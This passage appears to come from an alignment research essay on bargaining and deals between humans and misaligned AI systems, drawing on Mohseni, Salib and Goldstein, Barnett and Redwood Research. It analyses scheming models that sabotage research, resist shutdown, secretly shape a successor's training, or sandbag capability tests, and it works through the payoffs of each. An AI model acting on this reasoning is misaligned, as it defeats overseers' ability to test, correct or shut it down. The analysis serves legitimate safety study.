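Mohseni illustrates δ with fighting and with the loss of land, energy or materials to AI systems that compete for them. Counting lost human capacity as well goes beyond the paper but fits the definition. By this measure, the company whose output without AI fell from 100 units a month to 40 has lost 60% of what it could once produce, while the company that kept its staff has lost nothing. On this reading, δ can grow even if every AI system behaves well, because people have stopped training human successors.

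The model covers a single bargain, so it treats a month without AI the same as a permanent stop. It also holds s fixed while δ rises, whereas people usually become dependent because AI makes them more productive. If δ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 while s rose from 5 to 8, humans facing a strong bargainer would get 0.55, almost as much as the original 0.57. Dependence that brings large productivity gains may therefore leave people only slightly worse off, but letting skills disappear without such gains hurts them with nothing to offset the loss.

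To see how much bargaining matters, Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. Exchange could have left both sides better off in 62% of them, but the agreement did so in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't forecasts.

Once exchange is no longer enough, people remain better off than before AI only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures this care as the weight, between 0 and 1, that the AI gives to the human payoff. For a fully independent AI with x_h at 0.2, the weight must be at least 0.76 if the AI's output per unit of resources is 10, and at least 0.97 if it is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units. The required weight stops rising if the AI's goal can be satisfied, rather than always advanced with more resources.

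The AI's need for people also protects some of them much better than others. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls an input the AI can't do without, such as computing. That group stays above its former level without any care from the AI until independence reaches about 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them with a weight of 0.81 to do the same, even when independence is only 0.5. A chip maker's leverage over AI is therefore of limited help to a hospital that can't run without AI. The gap at 0.5 disappears without Mohseni's assumptions that the majority bargains less well and loses more if bargaining fails.

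### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more hopeful about what two parties with different goals can achieve by trading. They start from present law, under which an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that finds its system misaligned has good reason to turn it off or reprogram it. The system then has good reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act against it. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

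The proposed solution is to let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might supply a cancer cure in exchange for computing power. Each such trade is small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more gives both sides a reason not to attack each other. The AI would also have property to lose, so fines could deter it. A promise not to shut the system down wouldn't be enough, because people could break it later. A contract not to destroy each other couldn't be enforced, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue.

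Suppose an AI expects to trade with humans for ten years and gains 4 units a year from doing so, while an attack would gain it 30. Trade is worth 40 in total, so the AI does better by keeping the peace. If it learned to do for itself half of what it bought from people, trade might be worth only 20, and the attack would look better.

Salib and Goldstein think trade could stay worthwhile for longer than many people expect, even if AI becomes better than humans at everything. If an AI can do research worth 100 units an hour or maintenance worth 10, and a person can do maintenance worth 5, then two hours of the person's work would free the AI for an hour of research. The AI could pay the person almost 50 units an hour and still gain from the trade.

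This is the principle of comparative advantage, and it holds as long as the AI's time is scarce. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, makes the same argument with one exception. If people can turn energy into more computing, taking the energy that keeps humans alive could become profitable. Mohseni adds that what people contribute has to be worth more than the share they need, so being useful isn't enough. American horses did useful work until tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, and then most of the horse population disappeared.

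The disagreement is partly due to considering different stages of AI development. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which, in a passage Mohseni quotes, "may simply not need anything from humans." Their argument is much stronger for the less capable systems that most proposed deals involve, because those systems need almost everything from people.

Human dependence on AI labor makes trade more valuable to people, so they have less reason to attack first, and an AI that knows this has less reason to strike before they do. Dependence could therefore make peace more likely while shrinking the human share of the gains. The prisoner's dilemma compares peace with war, not the terms of one peace with another, and a safe peace can still leave people worse off than they were before AI.

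*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) also argues for giving AIs legal rights. Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it steals, the authorities may deactivate it and it will make no more paperclips, but if it can own property, it can earn money and buy paperclips instead. He concludes that, under well-designed laws, the vast majority of misaligned systems would have no compelling practical reason to harm people.

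Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that an AI with property might do even better by also secretly starting a pandemic. He expected people to have less to offer over time, until even the best deal they could get was terrible. Barnett replied that humans have conflicting goals too, and mostly cooperate because societies make cheating a poor strategy. That depends on catching cheats, which seems realistic if the cheat is a paperclip-making AI of human ability, but much less so if it can outwit the police.

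Following Barnett, Mohseni adds that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. It has no need to force them to work, and if it can get what it wants without taking anything they have, δ is zero and they keep their former standard of living. But Mohseni doubts that an AI with an open-ended goal would leave people's land and energy alone.

Lost human capacity weakens Barnett's case even if the AI is harmless. Suppose every AI system stopped working for people tomorrow and took nothing with it. The company that could make only 40 units without AI would still be far below the 100 it made before AI. People can count on a peaceful separation leaving them no worse off than they were before AI only if they can still do the work.

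### The price of a deal and the gain from it

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers bargaining on a much smaller scale than between two populations. In its central example, a developer donates to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI demonstrates its misalignment, stops sabotaging research, reports security flaws and doesn't try to take over. The AI can spend part of the money once the developer has checked part of the work. Most of the money stays invested until people have better tools for judging whether the AI kept its word.

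The least an AI will accept in a deal depends on what it could get without one, and the most a developer will offer depends on what the developer would lose without one. Suppose CoCo-Q, the misaligned model that does all of a company's software engineering, has a 1% chance without a deal of an outcome worth 500 units to it. It then won't accept less than 5. The developer wants a year of honest work from it. The table compares a developer that could have people do much of this work with one that couldn't.

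| | Developer with fallback capacity | Dependent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Least the AI would accept | 5 | 5 |
| Most the developer would pay | 15 | 45 |
| Price if they split the gain equally | 10 | 25 |
| Developer's gain from the deal | 5 | 20 |

Dependence raises the price from 10 to 25, even though CoCo-Q offers the same work and has the same alternative. The most the developer would pay rises this far only if no other model can do the work. Redwood Research likewise notes that this depends on whether people could make a deal with a different AI.

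The dependent developer also gains more from agreeing, 20 instead of 5, because its position without a deal is worse. This means the two sides can reach a deal despite more distrust. If CoCo-Q thought there was only a 25% chance of getting paid, it would want a promise of at least 20. The developer with fallback capacity would refuse, since the work is worth only 15 to it, but the dependent developer could still offer enough.

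The later taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs warns that distrust can wipe out the whole gain from a deal in this way. Dependence reduces that problem, so AI companies may become more willing to try deals as they rely more on AI labor. They would be giving more for cooperation that they could have gotten for little, or done without, a few years earlier.

### Keeping promises to a system people still need

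Once the AI has done its part, a developer can keep the money it promised. The AI can't sue, and the taxonomy of barriers suggests that people may feel free to take back a payment because they don't expect to lose much future trade. A developer that needs the AI's cooperation next year has more to lose by breaking the deal.

Suppose each developer in the table expects its yearly gain from cooperation to stay the same for the next five years, and breaking the promise has a 30% chance of ending the cooperation. The developer with fallback capacity would save 10 by not paying, and its expected loss would be 7.5 (30% of 25), so it does better by breaking the promise. The dependent developer would save 25, but its expected loss would be 30 (30% of 100), so it does better by paying.

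Dependence could help the two sides make a deal because the AI could withhold work if the developer broke a promise, and Redwood Research considers doubts about human promises the central obstacle to such deals. But the AI may never find out that the developer broke its promise, and the developer might retrain the AI instead of paying it. A model that has been withdrawn from use has no more work to withhold, so a developer would pay it mainly to keep a good reputation with later models.

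Delay further weakens the developer's incentive to pay. Redwood Research's plan defers most of the payment until society has stabilized after the arrival of powerful AI. CoCo-Q would be long out of date by then, so people might lose nothing by cheating it, even if they depended on AI more than ever. Putting the money in an independent foundation at the start is therefore safer than relying on the developer's future needs. Small immediate payments are safer still, and they give later systems a record of kept promises.

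The need for further cooperation can also lead a developer to pay for bad work because it can't risk a dispute. If CoCo-Q delivered only half of what it had promised, the developer with fallback capacity could withhold half the money and accept a few weeks of trouble. The dependent developer might pay in full to keep its software running, and CoCo-Q would then have little reason to do better the next year.

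### An AI that will soon be out of date

People's dependence doesn't by itself improve what an early schemer can get elsewhere. In the table, CoCo-Q's minimum stays at 5 because it still expects a more capable model to replace it. If it has six months to make a deal and the developer can wait for the next model, the deal may settle much closer to 5 than to 45.

Redwood Research describes two ways such a model might gain from its successor besides being rewarded for its help. The successor might happen to have similar goals, or the older model might secretly shape the successor's training. Neither looks very promising. The developer had already failed to give the older model the intended goals, and the older model would have to succeed at a similar task in secret, with fewer chances to test its work.

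Heavy reliance on AI research could improve the older model's chance of shaping its successor. A model has little influence on its successor if it only grades some of the successor's answers, but much more if it writes the training code and runs the whole process. If this greater influence raised CoCo-Q's chance of getting its 500 units from 1% to 3%, its minimum price would rise from 5 to 15. The developer with fallback capacity would then have nothing to gain from a deal, and the dependent developer would pay 30 instead of 25 if it and CoCo-Q still split the gain equally.

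Dependence can also delay a model's replacement. If switching models would disrupt a company for a year, its current model will probably stay in service longer, so it has less reason to hurry into a deal. Early schemers are good partners for a deal because their alternative is weak, but it stays weak only while developers actually replace them and keep them out of their successors' training.

### Which deals suffer most

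People may want to buy restraint, useful work or evidence from a misaligned AI, and dependence affects these purchases very differently.

| What people buy | When they can check it | What dependence does |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint, under threat of shutdown | Often only much later | Can make the threat empty |
| Restraint, in exchange for payment | Often only much later | Raises the price and makes it harder to withhold payment |
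| Useful work | At once for some tasks, after years for others | Raises the price, especially if only AI can check the work |
| Evidence that people can check at once | Before they pay | Does little, unless people can't afford to act on the evidence |

Dependence most weakens deals in which an AI holds back under threat of shutdown, because the AI has no reason to comply once people are too dependent to carry out the threat. This restraint is also hard to check. Nearly every copy of the model would have to hold back whenever it could do serious damage, perhaps for years, and people couldn't tell from a month without incident whether the copies were cooperating or waiting.

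Paying an AI for restraint works somewhat better. Redwood Research expects that an AI with money invested in a future that humans control would have a reason to keep its word, even if nobody could check until later. The payment can give it this reason without a credible threat of shutdown. But the AI must still expect to lose the money if it misbehaves, which again requires people who can detect the misbehavior and withstand a dispute.

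Evidence is much easier to buy. An AI could point to a backdoor in the company's code, engineers could confirm that it works, and the foundation could get its money the same day. A single copy of the model can provide the evidence, and nobody has to trust it afterwards. If the price is too high, the developer can decline and lose only the information. Repairing the backdoor doesn't require the company to stop using AI.

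Evidence of misalignment is less useful to a company that can't act on it. A dependent company therefore gains little from weak evidence, though strong evidence can still make a shutdown worthwhile. In the earlier example, people who would lose 20 units by stopping a system do so only if they think the risk of serious harm is above 10%. Evidence that raises their estimate from 5% to 8% doesn't change their decision, but evidence that raises it to 50% leads them to stop the system. An AI that understands this will ask for compensation before it provides evidence.

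Mohseni's results on capability tests show what that compensation might have to cover. If people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on the tests, whether or not it is misaligned. Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 to the AI, hiding its ability lowers its payoff by 1, and the tests catch it 30% of the time. Hiding is then worth 6 on average (70% of 10, minus 1), so the developer would have to offer more than 6 for an honest result. If the tests caught it 80% of the time, hiding would be worth only 1.

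Dependence could make it less risky for an AI to be honest about what it can do. An AI that knows people depend on it too much to stop it has less reason to hide its abilities, although it may still fear retraining. A developer might then learn more about its systems just as it became less able to act on what it learned.

Useful work falls between evidence and restraint in how easily people can check it. They can run a program to see whether it works, but they may not know for years whether an AI did its best on safety research. The taxonomy of barriers suggests paying an AI for a month of honest work, then using that work to train another model to take over. The AI would ask for more in return because it would be helping to replace itself.

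A developer could use the same approach to rebuild its fallback capacity, by paying a model to explain its code, write instructions that people can follow and teach new engineers. A model that expected to stay in service for ten years would ask for a lot, since it would be giving up its future leverage. An early schemer that expects its successor to arrive in six months has little future leverage, so it should ask for much less.
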